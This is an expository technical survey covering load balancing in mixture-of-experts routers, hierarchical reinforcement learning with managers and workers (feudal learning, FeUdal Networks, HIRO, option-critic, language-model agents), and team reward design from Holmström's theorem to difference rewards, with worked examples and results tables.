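If the values of pₖ are fixed, the best choice for each token is the K experts with the highest γᵢₖ + pₖ. This is the same rule as selection with a bias. The method then uses each expert's load Aₖ to correct its number, with a step size ε:

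pₖ ← pₖ + ε(L − Aₖ)

The router therefore becomes less likely to choose an overloaded expert. A negative bias acts like the shadow price of capital in a firm. In the example, one more place at A would let token 3 return and raise the total affinity by 0.2, while one fewer place would lower it by 0.6. The final difference between the biases, 0.24, lies between these values.

DeepSeek's rule changes each bias by u regardless of the size of the imbalance, which is equivalent to setting ε = u/|L − Aₖ|. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, use the simpler rule of changing each bias in proportion to the imbalance. Wang and colleagues had tried this earlier and found slightly better balance but no improvement in perplexity.

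A full solver would repeat the two steps until the prices settled, and only then assign the tokens. The bias rule performs the two steps once per batch and applies the result to the next batch, so it relies on successive batches being similar.

Han and Zhong first analyse the case in which the scores never change. They assume that the tokens divide evenly among the experts, that there are no ties and that u is small enough. Every expert's load then comes within E − 1 tokens of L and stays there. In their experiments, a batch has 262,144 tokens, and each token goes to six of 64 experts. L is then 24,576 tokens, and the bound of 63 tokens is about a quarter of one percent of L.

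The guarantee applies only if the step u is very small. For any two experts, each token has a lead for one over the other, and u must be less than half the smallest difference between any two tokens' leads. In the four-token example the limit is 0.05, so a step of 0.06 works but the guarantee doesn't cover it. With 262,144 tokens, whose leads all lie between −1 and 1, the limit can't be higher than about 0.000004. Developers usually use a step of 0.001, which is more than 250 times as large, so the guarantee doesn't cover the method as they use it.

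Their second analysis lets the scores vary at random, but requires each expert's scores to come from a fixed distribution and the steps to shrink over time. Under further conditions, the total shortfall compared with the best fixed set of biases grows only logarithmically with the number of batches. As Hernanz points out, neither analysis lets the scores respond to the bias. In real training they do, because an expert that receives more tokens improves and its scores rise. The theory therefore explains how the bias allocates tokens at a given moment, but not whether it will stop the feedback that causes collapse.

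Han and Zhong also trained 216 models with a billion parameters each. They compared the penalty with three versions of the bias rule, using 54 combinations of settings for each method, and reported the run with the lowest validation loss.

| Method | Validation loss | Average imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 3.690 | 0.0744 |
| Bias, fixed step (DeepSeek's rule) | 3.654 | 0.0893 |
| Bias, proportional step shrinking as 1/n | 3.682 | 0.0889 |
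| Bias, proportional step shrinking as 1/√n | 3.646 | 0.0896 |

Here n is the number of updates so far. The penalty gave the best balance and the worst predictions, which is the trade-off that Wang and colleagues hoped to escape. The two studies' balance results are hard to compare, because Han and Zhong measured the average deviation from an even load and Wang and colleagues measured the worst. The best penalty also had a weight of 1, a thousand times that in Wang and colleagues' main comparison. All 216 models were trained on WikiText-103, a set of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, with roughly 200 passes through the data for each model. Large language models are seldom trained on the same data that many times.

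### How much text should the count cover?

Both the penalty and the bias depend on a count of tokens, and developers must choose how much text the count covers. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training software counted over a micro-batch, the few sequences that a device processes at once. The penalty then pushes the model to spread tokens evenly across experts within almost every document.

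Suppose one micro-batch contains only code and another only prose. The router sends all the code to expert A and all the prose to expert B, with scores of 0.9 for the chosen expert and 0.1 for the other. The load across both micro-batches is even, so a penalty computed over the two together is at its minimum, α. But each micro-batch sends all its tokens to one expert, so a penalty computed separately for each is 1.8α. The separate penalty therefore pushes the router to split code between both experts, even though the overall load is even.

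Qiu and colleagues instead added up the counts across devices, so that the penalty applied to the global batch, which is all the text used in one training update. This requires sending only one number per expert. If there are too few devices to process the global batch at once, the program keeps a running count.

| Total parameters | Sequences in the count | Perplexity | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
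| 3.4 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.17 → 8.04 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 15 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

The gain comes from the variety of the text in the global batch rather than from counting more tokens, which also reduces noise. When they counted only a random sample of tokens from the global batch, no larger than a micro-batch, the smallest model reached a perplexity of 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 with the full count. Weakening the penalty on micro-batches did not achieve the same result, since the best perplexity at any weight they tried was 8.154.

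Experts also began to specialise by subject. With the micro-batch count, no expert received more than 15% of the selections for code or maths in the layers examined. With the global count, many experts exceeded 20% for maths.

Routing patterns seem to form early in training. In one series of runs, perplexity was 7.20 with the global count and 7.38 with a count over two sequences. Switching from the two-sequence count to the global count after a tenth of training recovered only about half of the difference, and switching halfway through recovered a third.

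With the global count, each training step of the largest model took 5.8% longer, mostly because loads were uneven within micro-batches. Adding back a micro-batch penalty at 1% of the global penalty's weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. Combining a strong global penalty with a weak micro-batch penalty can therefore serve both model quality and training speed.

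These results also make it less clear why the bias did better in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Their formula for the penalty counts tokens within a sequence, whereas the bias uses the load of a batch. Qiu and colleagues tested both methods with the load counted over 512 sequences and over four. Over 512, perplexity was 8.04 with the penalty and 8.08 with the bias. Over four, it was 8.17 and 8.52, respectively. The amount of text mattered more than the method, although the comparison is imperfect because the penalty models used a softmax and the bias models a sigmoid.

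### Recent comparisons

Later studies disagree about which method is better. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, found that the penalty worked clearly better in a model with 10.3 billion parameters, the largest in the comparisons below.

| Study | Measure | Penalty | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Perplexity | 9.56 | 9.50 |
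| Sun, 16 experts | Perplexity | 12.46 | 11.13 |
| Sun, 64 experts | Perplexity | 10.00 | 10.30 |
| Qiu and colleagues, global count | Perplexity | 8.04 | 8.08 |
| Han and Zhong | Validation loss | 3.690 | 3.654 |
| Teng and colleagues, 10.3 billion parameters | Average test score (higher is better) | 0.663 | 0.643 |

Differences in settings could explain much of this. The penalty's weight ranged from 0.001 to 1, and Teng and colleagues used a bias step of 0.01 in their largest model, ten times the usual value. But the bias also did worse in their smaller model, which used the usual step. The softmax may be another factor, since Wang and colleagues found almost no improvement in perplexity with it.

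The study by Li and colleagues suggests that the choice matters little if the settings are sensible. They varied the penalty's weight and switched the bias on and off in models with up to 6.6 billion parameters. A very weak penalty with no bias performed worst. With up to 128 experts, no setting was clearly best. The number and size of the experts had a much larger effect on performance.

With more experts than that, a bias step of 0.001 made the models worse. Li and colleagues suspect that the step is too large. If the scores add up to one, the average score among 512 experts is about 0.002, so a single update moves the bias by about half the average score.

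Developers increasingly combine the methods. *DeepSeek-V4* uses the bias together with a slight penalty that prevents extreme imbalance within a sequence. In the first few expert layers, a fixed formula based on the token's identity replaces the learned router. This rules out collapse, but the same token always goes to the same experts, regardless of context.

Hernanz compares the methods used in six recent open models. Four use some form of bias, and two of these, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3, add a penalty. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses only a penalty, and the developers of the sixth model do not state their method. Kimi K3 calculates the bias directly from the previous batch's scores instead of adjusting it by a fixed step, because its developers found that a fixed step adapted slowly or oscillated. This is closer to solving the assignment problem, but still avoids using the current batch.

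Combining a bias with a penalty can still leave a single layer unbalanced. Hernanz cites the report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model trained with both. The busiest expert in its first expert layer received 4.8 times its fair share of the tokens early in training and about 12 times its fair share after 12 trillion training tokens. In the median layer, the busiest expert's load stayed near 1.2 times its fair share, so an average over layers could easily have hidden the problem.

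Hernanz's own experiments suggest one way in which a first layer can become overloaded. They compare AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that many developers have switched to. An optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes in a model's parameters. Hernanz measured the span of the biases in each layer, meaning the largest minus the smallest, which shows how much the biases are correcting the routing even when the loads look balanced. In the four-token example, the final span is 0.24.

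In a model with 55 million active parameters, Muon raised the span in the first expert layer from 0.084 to 0.194 on average. The vectors that reached that layer's router had become more alike, so the router tended to give the same experts high scores for every token. The bias needed hundreds of updates to correct this, and during that time the busiest expert received four to seven times its fair share of tokens. Subtracting the batch's average vector before routing removed the overload and barely changed the model's error. The models were tiny by current standards, and this cause may not apply to Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose developers used AdamW.

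An even load also does not guarantee that the experts are any good. Teng and colleagues argue that a router will sometimes choose a weak expert, and that balancing methods do nothing to improve that expert. Their method keeps the load penalty but also tracks a running average of the errors on the tokens each expert handles. In training, it gives more weight to errors on tokens sent to the experts with the highest averages.

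This raised the average test score of the 10.3-billion-parameter model from 0.663 to 0.677. In the smaller model, all four settings tested beat the standard method. When some tokens were forced to go to experts that the router had ranked in the middle, the increase in error was 4.3% smaller than in a model trained the standard way, a modest improvement in how well the model copes with a bad allocation.

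## Managers and workers in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Many tasks need a long series of decisions whose success becomes clear only at the end. Reinforcement learning trains a program for such tasks by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and may receive a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of later rewards, with distant rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value.

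If the only reward comes after a thousand steps, it is hard to tell which steps helped. Hierarchical reinforcement learning addresses this by splitting the policy in two. A manager policy sets a subgoal every so often, and a worker policy chooses actions to reach it. The manager usually learns from the task's reward, while the worker often has a separate reward for reaching subgoals, which is its local incentive.

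### Feudal learning

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton built a hierarchy with several levels, in which each manager sets the tasks and rewards for the level below.

The first is *reward hiding*. A manager rewards a worker for carrying out its order, whether or not the order was good. A worker that fails to carry out the order gets nothing, even if its actions happen to achieve the goal the manager was given.

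The second is *information hiding*. A worker receives its own order but not the larger task its manager was given from above. Higher managers get no information about how the levels below carried out an order. Each manager observes the world only in as much detail as its own choices require.

Reward hiding helps because a worker can learn from bad orders. Suppose an untrained manager sends a worker to the right room one time in ten. If the worker learned only from the final reward, it would get useful feedback on at most a tenth of its trips. With reward hiding, it learns from every trip how to reach the room it was sent to, and it may become good at this before the system first completes the whole task. These skills remain useful if the goal later moves.

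The risk is that if the manager's order leaves something out, the worker's reward will too. Wells Fargo's bankers worked under something like reward hiding, since the bank rewarded them for meeting sales targets whether or not the targets made sense. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, object that methods based on subgoals don't account for how a change in a worker's behaviour affects the overall objective.

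Dayan and Hinton tested their system on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden goal. The top manager covered the whole maze, and each level below divided its areas into quarters. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring area, or a search within the current one. Managers updated their estimates only when the levels below had carried out their orders, so they did not learn from lucky accidents.

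At first, the feudal system took longer to reach the goal than ordinary single-level reinforcement learning, because it wasted many moves on impossible orders and on searches in the wrong places. Later it learned much faster, because a manager could send it straight across the maze to a promising area. The same pattern appeared after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the advantage means little.

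They also acknowledged several drawbacks. Workers had to learn to carry out every order, including useless ones. The division into quarters sometimes led the system to take a longer route. More seriously, a manager that sees only large areas may lack the details it needs to predict what will happen next, which can make a task impossible to learn.

### A subgoal reached in the wrong way

Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from beyond a doorway. The manager sends the worker to the doorway first and then to the parcel. The worker gets a reward of 10 for reaching the doorway and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 4 steps but pushes a crate into the corridor beyond, which blocks the way to the parcel. A detour takes 7 steps and leaves the crate alone. The system gets a reward of 20 for fetching the parcel.

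Let w be the share of this task reward that the designer adds to the worker's own reward.

| Route to the doorway | Worker's own reward | Later task reward | Total if w = 0 | Total if w = 0.1 | Total if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Detour | 3 | 20 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

If the worker gets no share of the task reward, it learns the direct route and ruins the manager's next step. It switches to the detour once 3 + 20w exceeds 6, or when w is above 0.15.

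This works only if the worker's training counts rewards that arrive after it reaches the subgoal. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), for example, the low-level policy maximises only the rewards it receives up to the end of the current subtask. A worker with that objective would take the direct route whatever the value of w.

The system also has to be fairly good at the next step. If it fetches the parcel only one time in ten when the corridor is clear, the expected task reward is 2, and w has to exceed 1.5. So the task reward is least able to correct the worker early in training, when reward hiding is most useful. Sharing a reward also raises the question of how much of it each part earned, as in any team.

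Alternatively, the manager could set better subgoals, such as a point beside the crate and then the doorway. The worker would avoid the crate without having any information about the parcel.

### FeUdal Networks

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, brought the feudal idea to neural networks at DeepMind. Their manager converts what it observes into a vector s, a list of numbers that summarises the situation, and sets a direction g in which that vector should change. The worker's reward for following directions is

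rₜ = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed over i from 1 to c

Here sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ is the change in the situation over the last i steps, and gₜ₋ᵢ is the direction the manager set at the start of those steps. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The reward averages the cosine over the last c steps, and Vezhnevets and colleagues set c to 10.

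For example, if the direction is (1, 0) and the situation changes by (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. A change of (1, 0) or (5, 0) scores 1, because the length of the change doesn't matter. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift the situation in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point.

The manager learns from the game's reward alone, with no training signal from the worker. When the return is better than expected, training turns the manager's direction towards the change that actually took place.

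The worker learns from a weighted sum of the game's reward and the reward for following directions, so this system only partly hides the game's reward from the worker. When an experiment hid the game's reward completely, the worker did worse than in the full system, but better than in a version that had no reward for following directions and trained the manager through the worker. The best weight on following directions varied by game.

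The main comparison was with an ordinary recurrent network, which has a memory but no manager. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, the ordinary network needed more than 300 million training steps to get through the first room, which is worth 400 points. The FeUdal network did so in under 200 million and later scored up to 2,600. It also did much better on several other games, including Frostbite, where it scored seven times as much as the next best agent. On four memory tasks in a 3D world, it learned faster and scored higher.

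The ordinary network did better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that planning far ahead matters little in Seaquest and Breakout. Their Atari curves average the best five of 100 runs with randomly chosen settings, so they show each method at its best rather than how it usually performs.

### HIRO and the changing worker

FeUdal Networks learn from fresh experience. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to reuse old experience as well, because trials on a real robot are slow. Their system, HIRO, sets goals as changes in what the robot can observe, such as its position and the angles of its joints. The worker's reward is the negative of its distance from the target:

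rₜ = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

If the robot is at position 2 and the goal is +5, the target is 7. After it moves to 3, the remaining goal is +4 and the worker's reward is −4.

Reusing old experience creates a problem for the manager because the worker's behavior changes as it learns. Suppose the manager once set a goal of +5, but the untrained worker moved the robot only 2 and happened to find a reward there. The worker has since learned to move the full 5. If the manager trains on the old record, it will learn that a goal of +5 leads to that reward, when the same goal would now take the robot past it.

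HIRO fixes this by relabelling the goal. It considers ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred and eight random goals near that change. It then replaces the original goal with the candidate that would make the current worker most likely to repeat the old actions. In this example, the new label would probably be close to +2.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In Ant Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. In Ant Maze, it has to reach the end of a bent corridor. In Ant Push, if the robot heads straight for its target, it pushes a block into its own path, much like the crate, so it has to go around the block and push it aside. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a chasm and cross on it. The table gives the average score for Ant Gather and the success rate for the other tasks, after 10 million training steps.

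| Method | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| HIRO with a direction-based reward | 0.85 | 16% | 6% | 7% |
| HIRO with the main FeUdal features | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VIME (one policy with extra exploration) | 1.42 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

HIRO's worker received no task reward, so HIRO's success on Ant Push shows that a manager can learn to set subgoals that keep its own next step possible. The poor results for the FeUdal features are weaker evidence, because Nachum and colleagues had no official code for FeUdal Networks and rebuilt parts of the design inside their own system.

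Without relabelling, HIRO did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall. Training the worker first, then freezing it, also stops it from changing while the manager learns. This helped in Ant Gather but hurt performance in the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed new skills at each stage. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later found that HIRO's relabelling beat a hindsight-based alternative in an ant maze, and that both learned faster than a system without relabelling.

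### How learned hierarchies fail

A manager can set goals that its worker cannot reach. This slowed the feudal system in the maze, and both later systems partly address it. One gives the worker directions, which are easier to follow than exact targets, and the other relabels past experience, replacing a goal that the worker missed with one that fits what it did. Training the worker on a wider range of goals is less promising. When Nachum and colleagues added randomly chosen goals to the worker's past experience, it learned faster at first but soon stopped improving, perhaps because it now had to satisfy almost any goal.

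Other failures arise when every level learns from the task reward alone. An *option* is a worker policy with a rule for when to hand control back to the manager, which then picks the next option. The option-critic method of Bacon and colleagues learns the options and their stopping rules together, without subgoals. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which discusses the method in connection with routing, explains that training makes the current option less likely to stop if it is worth more than the manager's average choice would be.

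Vezhnevets and colleagues describe two ways in which such systems degenerate. In one, a single option does the whole task and the others are useless, which resembles routing collapse. In the other, the manager changes options at every step, so it controls every move and each option amounts to little more than a single action.

Options shrink because the task reward does not favor longer ones. Bacon and colleagues point out that single actions are enough, in theory, to solve any such task. An option that lasts several steps can lower the return if a better one becomes available midway. To counter the shrinking, they added 0.01 to the estimated advantage of continuing an option.

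In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified the margin as a *deliberation cost*. Choosing a new option takes computation, so each switch should carry a penalty. Suppose the current option is worth 9.99 and the manager's average choice is worth 10. Without a penalty, training makes the option more likely to stop. With a penalty of 0.02, continuing is better by 0.01.

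Without this cost, the probability of stopping rose quickly to 100% in their Atari experiments. With it, options in the maze game Amidar lasted longer and ended mainly at intersections, where the player has to choose a direction. The table shows final scores for the simplest version of the cost.

| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
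| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate cost helped in every game, and a larger one began to do harm. However, the published scores for A3C, the single-level method that Harb and colleagues built on, were 6,723 on Asterix, 552 on Breakout and 28,766 on Hero. The games started differently in those tests, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think the hierarchy improved play in these three games.

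*The Termination Critic* (2019) trains the stopping rule on a separate objective that favours options ending in a small and predictable set of states, whatever reward those states bring. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) builds on this but favours diversity among options.

### Does the hierarchy bring the gain?

Bacon and colleagues introduced option-critic with a maze of four rooms. Agents do better in this maze when they have more options, and later work treated this as evidence for options. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested that explanation by forcing every option to stop after one step. In a version of the maze with a penalty for every step, going from one option to eight cut the expected journey from 963 steps to 117 with learned stopping rules and to 122 with forced stopping. Letting options last longer therefore contributed almost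 nothing to the improvement.

The problem lay in the options themselves, because in each square an option quickly settled on the first action that looked good and almost never tried another. In one variant of the maze, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in 59% of squares. Adding more options did not improve any individual option, but all eight were wrong in only 3.9% of squares.

Liu and Jing then made the options take a random action 10% of the time during training. The table shows the expected number of steps to the goal after training, with that randomness switched off and forced stopping in every case.

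| Number of options | Trained without random actions | Trained with random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 963 | 37 |
| 2 | 822 | 45 |
| 4 | 384 | 55 |
| 8 | 122 | 85 |

Once the options explored properly, the system worked best with a single option, and each additional one made it slower. The extra options had only been compensating for a fault in the learning method, and they also gave the manager more chances to choose badly. With eight options and no random actions, the manager picked a bad option in 43% of squares even though a good one was available.

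Liu and Jing also prove that if the manager and the stopping rule use the same value estimates, the learned rule amounts to stopping at every step, because the current option can never be worth more than the best one. When the manager explores but the stopping rule does not, the rule can block the manager from trying other options. In the original version of the maze, which gives a reward only at the goal, learned stopping shortened journeys by 12–24% with two options and lengthened them by 11–37% with eight.

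These results come from one algorithm in small mazes, though neural-network versions with continuous movement also needed only one option once that option explored. They do not cover systems like HIRO, in which the worker has its own reward. For such systems, Liu and Jing cite Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), who attributed most of the benefit of goal-setting hierarchies to better exploration by the manager. HIRO's results only partly fit this explanation. A single ordinary policy made almost no progress on the ant tasks, but VIME, which was designed to explore, also failed on the three navigation tasks. If exploration explains HIRO's advantage, it must be a kind of exploration that setting subgoals makes easier.

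### Hierarchies with language models

A hierarchy can also reduce computation, whether or not it improves the policy. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studies robots in which a large vision-language model gives verbal commands to a smaller model that controls movement. Running the large model takes a lot of computation, so it issues a new command only when a timer runs out or a detector reports success. *Select-to-Act* (2026) also uses a fixed interval and trains the two levels on different objectives. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a language model chooses among skills written as code. As long as that code stays the same, HIRO's problem of a changing worker does not arise.

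Language-model agents particularly need better credit assignment. Zhang (2026) explains in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that an agent may take 10 to 100 turns or more and learn only at the end whether it succeeded. If training spreads that result evenly across the turns, a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

*HiPER* (2026) separates planning from action. On each turn, a language model decides whether to keep its current subgoal or write a new one, and then chooses an action. The same model sets the subgoals and chooses the actions, whereas in Kimi K2.5 a trained orchestrator directs separate subagents. HiPER's training still gives separate credit to the decision to switch, the new subgoal and the action.

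Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, found that HiPER's subgoals came to last fewer turns, much as options do. By the end of training, HiPER replaced a subgoal that had lasted one turn on 55% of all turns in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on 60% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Their method, STAC, subtracts 0.1 from the credit for switching subgoals after one turn and from the credit for keeping a subgoal that has lasted at least eight turns. It leaves the task reward and the credit for subgoals and actions unchanged.

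Replacements after a single turn fell to 7% in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop. The table gives success rates from the best point in training, averaged over three runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, Qwen3-0.6B | WebShop, Qwen3-0.6B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-1B | WebShop, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (single level) | 37.5% | 44.7% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| GiGPO (single level) | 59.1% | 51.3% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
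| HiPER | 83.3% | 61.4% | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| HiPER with STAC | 91.4% | 69.3% | 52.1% | 17.6% |

With a somewhat larger model of 1.5 billion parameters, STAC added only 3.9 points in ALFWorld. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the benefit may be even smaller in the models that companies deploy.

Longer subgoals are also only a proxy for good planning. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.4 cut early replacements in ALFWorld from 7% to 2%, but success fell from 91.4% to 87.5%. The stronger penalty probably prevented some useful replacements.

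With the Qwen model, HiPER beat the better single-level method in ALFWorld by 24 points, even though on most turns it replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. Much of that gain must therefore come from something other than lasting subgoals. Writing down a subgoal before acting may help, and so may assigning credit separately to planning and action. HiPER also trains a critic to predict future reward, while GRPO and GiGPO have no critic. A single-level agent with a similar critic would be a fairer comparison.

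## Team rewards: paying each member for its own contribution

The simplest way to reward a team is to give every member the team's result as its reward. No member can then gain by harming the team, for example by overdrawing a resource it shares with another module. But in a large team, the effect of one member's action on the result is hard to detect. Suppose 100 members are all still choosing at random between adding 1 to the result and subtracting 1 from it. Switching one member's choice changes the result by 2, while the other 99 choices typically move it up or down by about 10.

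Sharing the result also weakens the motive to work when effort is a burden. A member who receives a hundredth of the team's output gains only a hundredth of what its extra work produces, but bears the whole burden of that work. This makes it tempting to free-ride, or contribute little while receiving an equal share.

### Holmström's theorem

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) studies free-riding in a team whose members can all observe its output but not each other's effort. It shows that if the team's whole output, and no more, is divided among the members, no sharing rule can make efficient effort an equilibrium, meaning that no member would gain by changing only their own effort.

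Suppose a team has two members, each unit of effort adds 1 to output, and each member's cost is half the square of its effort. The surplus, which is output minus the cost of effort, peaks at 1 when both members supply 1 unit. If they split the output equally, each keeps only half of what its extra effort produces, so each supplies only 0.5 units and the surplus falls to 0.75. In a team of ten that splits output equally, each member supplies 0.1 units, and the surplus is 0.95 out of a possible 5.

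*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) explains why no other split works. Suppose both members work at the efficient level, and then one cuts effort from 1 to 0.9. Output falls by 0.1, and that member saves effort worth 0.095. To deter this, the rule has to cut the member's pay by at least 0.095. But nobody can tell who slacked, so the rule has to cut both members' pay by that much. The cuts total at least 0.19, when there is only 0.1 less to share. In a team of n, the cuts have to add up to nearly n times the lost output.

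The problem disappears if the team can throw money away or give it to an outsider. For example, an owner could pay each member 0.6 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. A member who slacks then loses 0.6 and saves at most 0.5, so both work fully if each expects the other to. The owner keeps the remaining 0.8. Holmström concluded that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the workers.

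Under this scheme, if output comes to 1.9, the owner pays nobody and keeps 1.9 instead of 0.8, so the owner could profit by secretly paying one member to slack. All members doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because a member who expects no help would have to spend 2 on effort to earn 0.6.

Later researchers found ways to do without the owner. Rasmusen (1987) considered teams whose members dislike risk. After a shortfall, one member chosen at random collects a penalty from each of the others. The payments still add up to the output, but the risk of paying the penalty can matter more to members than the chance of collecting it.

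Battaglini's *Joint Production in Teams* showed that measuring output in several ways can also help. If each of n members makes one choice of effort, a rule that shares out all the output can almost always achieve efficiency when the number of separate measures exceeds n/(n − 1), and not otherwise. A team of ten therefore needs two measures, and a team of two needs three.

Holmström's theorem is less of an obstacle in machine learning. Training rewards are numbers rather than money, so their total doesn't have to equal the value of what the team produces, and using more computation doesn't lower a network's reward unless its designer adds a penalty for it. Learning from a shared result is still difficult.

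### Two demands on a member's reward

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) states two properties that a member's reward should have. Rewards are *factored* if a change in one member's action, with the others' actions held fixed, raises that member's reward exactly when it raises the global objective. A reward's *learnability* is how strongly it responds to the member's own action, divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's.

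When every member is rewarded for the team's shared result, the reward is always "factored", meaning that an action that raises a member's reward also raises the team's result. But the reward's "learnability" falls as the team grows, because each member finds it harder to tell how its own actions affect the reward. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* compares this kind of reward to stock options, which align employees with the company but work better in small companies, where employees can see how their work affects the share price.

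Rewards that add up to the global objective are not necessarily factored. The two modules' earnings add up to the total, so any change that raises both must raise the total. But each module could raise its own earnings by drawing more, and when both did, the total fell from 36 to 32.

According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, rewards usually cannot both be factored and depend only on each member's own action. The practical aim is to keep them factored and remove as much of the noise from other members' actions as possible.

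### The difference reward

The difference reward does this by subtracting what the team would have achieved without the member. Let z be the actions of all the members and G(z) the global objective. The reward for member i is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here "without i" means replacing member i's action with a fixed default, such as doing nothing, while the others' actions stay the same. The second term does not depend on member i's action, so if only member i changes its action, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount. The reward is therefore factored.

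The second term does depend on what the others do, so subtracting it removes much of the noise. In the team of 100, it removes all the noise, and each member receives 1 or −1 for its own action. Wolpert and colleagues named this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed.

In the shared-resource example, G is (x1 + x2)(12 − x1 − x2). Without module 1, G would be x2(12 − x2). Module 1's reward is the difference, x1(12 − x1 − 2x2).

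| Reward for module 1 | Best draw if module 2 draws 3 | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings, x1(12 − x1 − x2) | 4.5 | 33.75 |
| Shared total, (x1 + x2)(12 − x1 − x2) | 3 | 36 |
| Difference reward, x1(12 − x1 − 2x2) | 3 | 36 |

When both modules draw 3, each receives a reward of 36 − 27 = 9. The two rewards add up to 18, only half of the output, so the difference reward guides the modules' choices but does not divide their output between them.

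Factoredness covers only changes made by one module at a time. If both modules start at 4, the best draw for each is 6 − 4 = 2. If both move to 2 at once, the best draw for each becomes 4 again, so they jump back and forth between 4 and 2 while the total stays at 32. Moving only halfway to the best draw would take both modules to 3 in one step.

The difference reward has the form of a Groves payment, but the modules don't report anything. The subtracted amount is also calculated differently. In the capital example, the charge was calculated with division A free to use all the capital once B was gone. Here, module 2 still draws 3 when module 1 is removed, and earns 27. If module 2 could adjust, it would draw 6 and earn 36, and module 1 would seem to contribute nothing.

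Wolpert and colleagues see an advantage in keeping the others' actions fixed, because the designer needs to know how to calculate G but doesn't have to predict how the rest of the system would have responded to a member's absence.

### Choosing a night at the bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested the difference reward on a version of a well-known puzzle about a crowded bar. Every week, each of 168 simulated agents chooses one of seven nights to attend. If x agents come on the same night, their total enjoyment is x·exp(−x/6), which is highest when x is 6. The agents learn from experience which nights bring them the most reward.

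There are four times as many agents as the seven nights can comfortably hold. The best arrangement puts 6 agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which is overcrowded.

If the agents at the bar divide each night's enjoyment equally, each receives exp(−x/6), which is higher on emptier nights. They therefore spread out until every night is overcrowded. In a typical run, total enjoyment after 2,000 weeks was 3.25 with this reward, 6.01 when every agent received the total for the whole week, and 13.05 with the difference reward, which produced the best arrangement.

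If rewards were shared equally, an agent in the crowd of 132 would gain by moving to a night with 6 people, where its share would be 0.31 instead of almost nothing. With the difference reward, it stays in the crowd, because moving would lower the other night's total from 2.21 to 2.18 and earn it about −0.03. Leaving simulated agents in the crowd is acceptable, but people would probably object to being among the 132.

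Rewarding everyone with the weekly total eventually led to the best arrangement, as expected from a factored reward. It took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. In a version where only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as with the difference reward. The difference reward also needs less information, because an agent only has to know how many others came on the night it chose.

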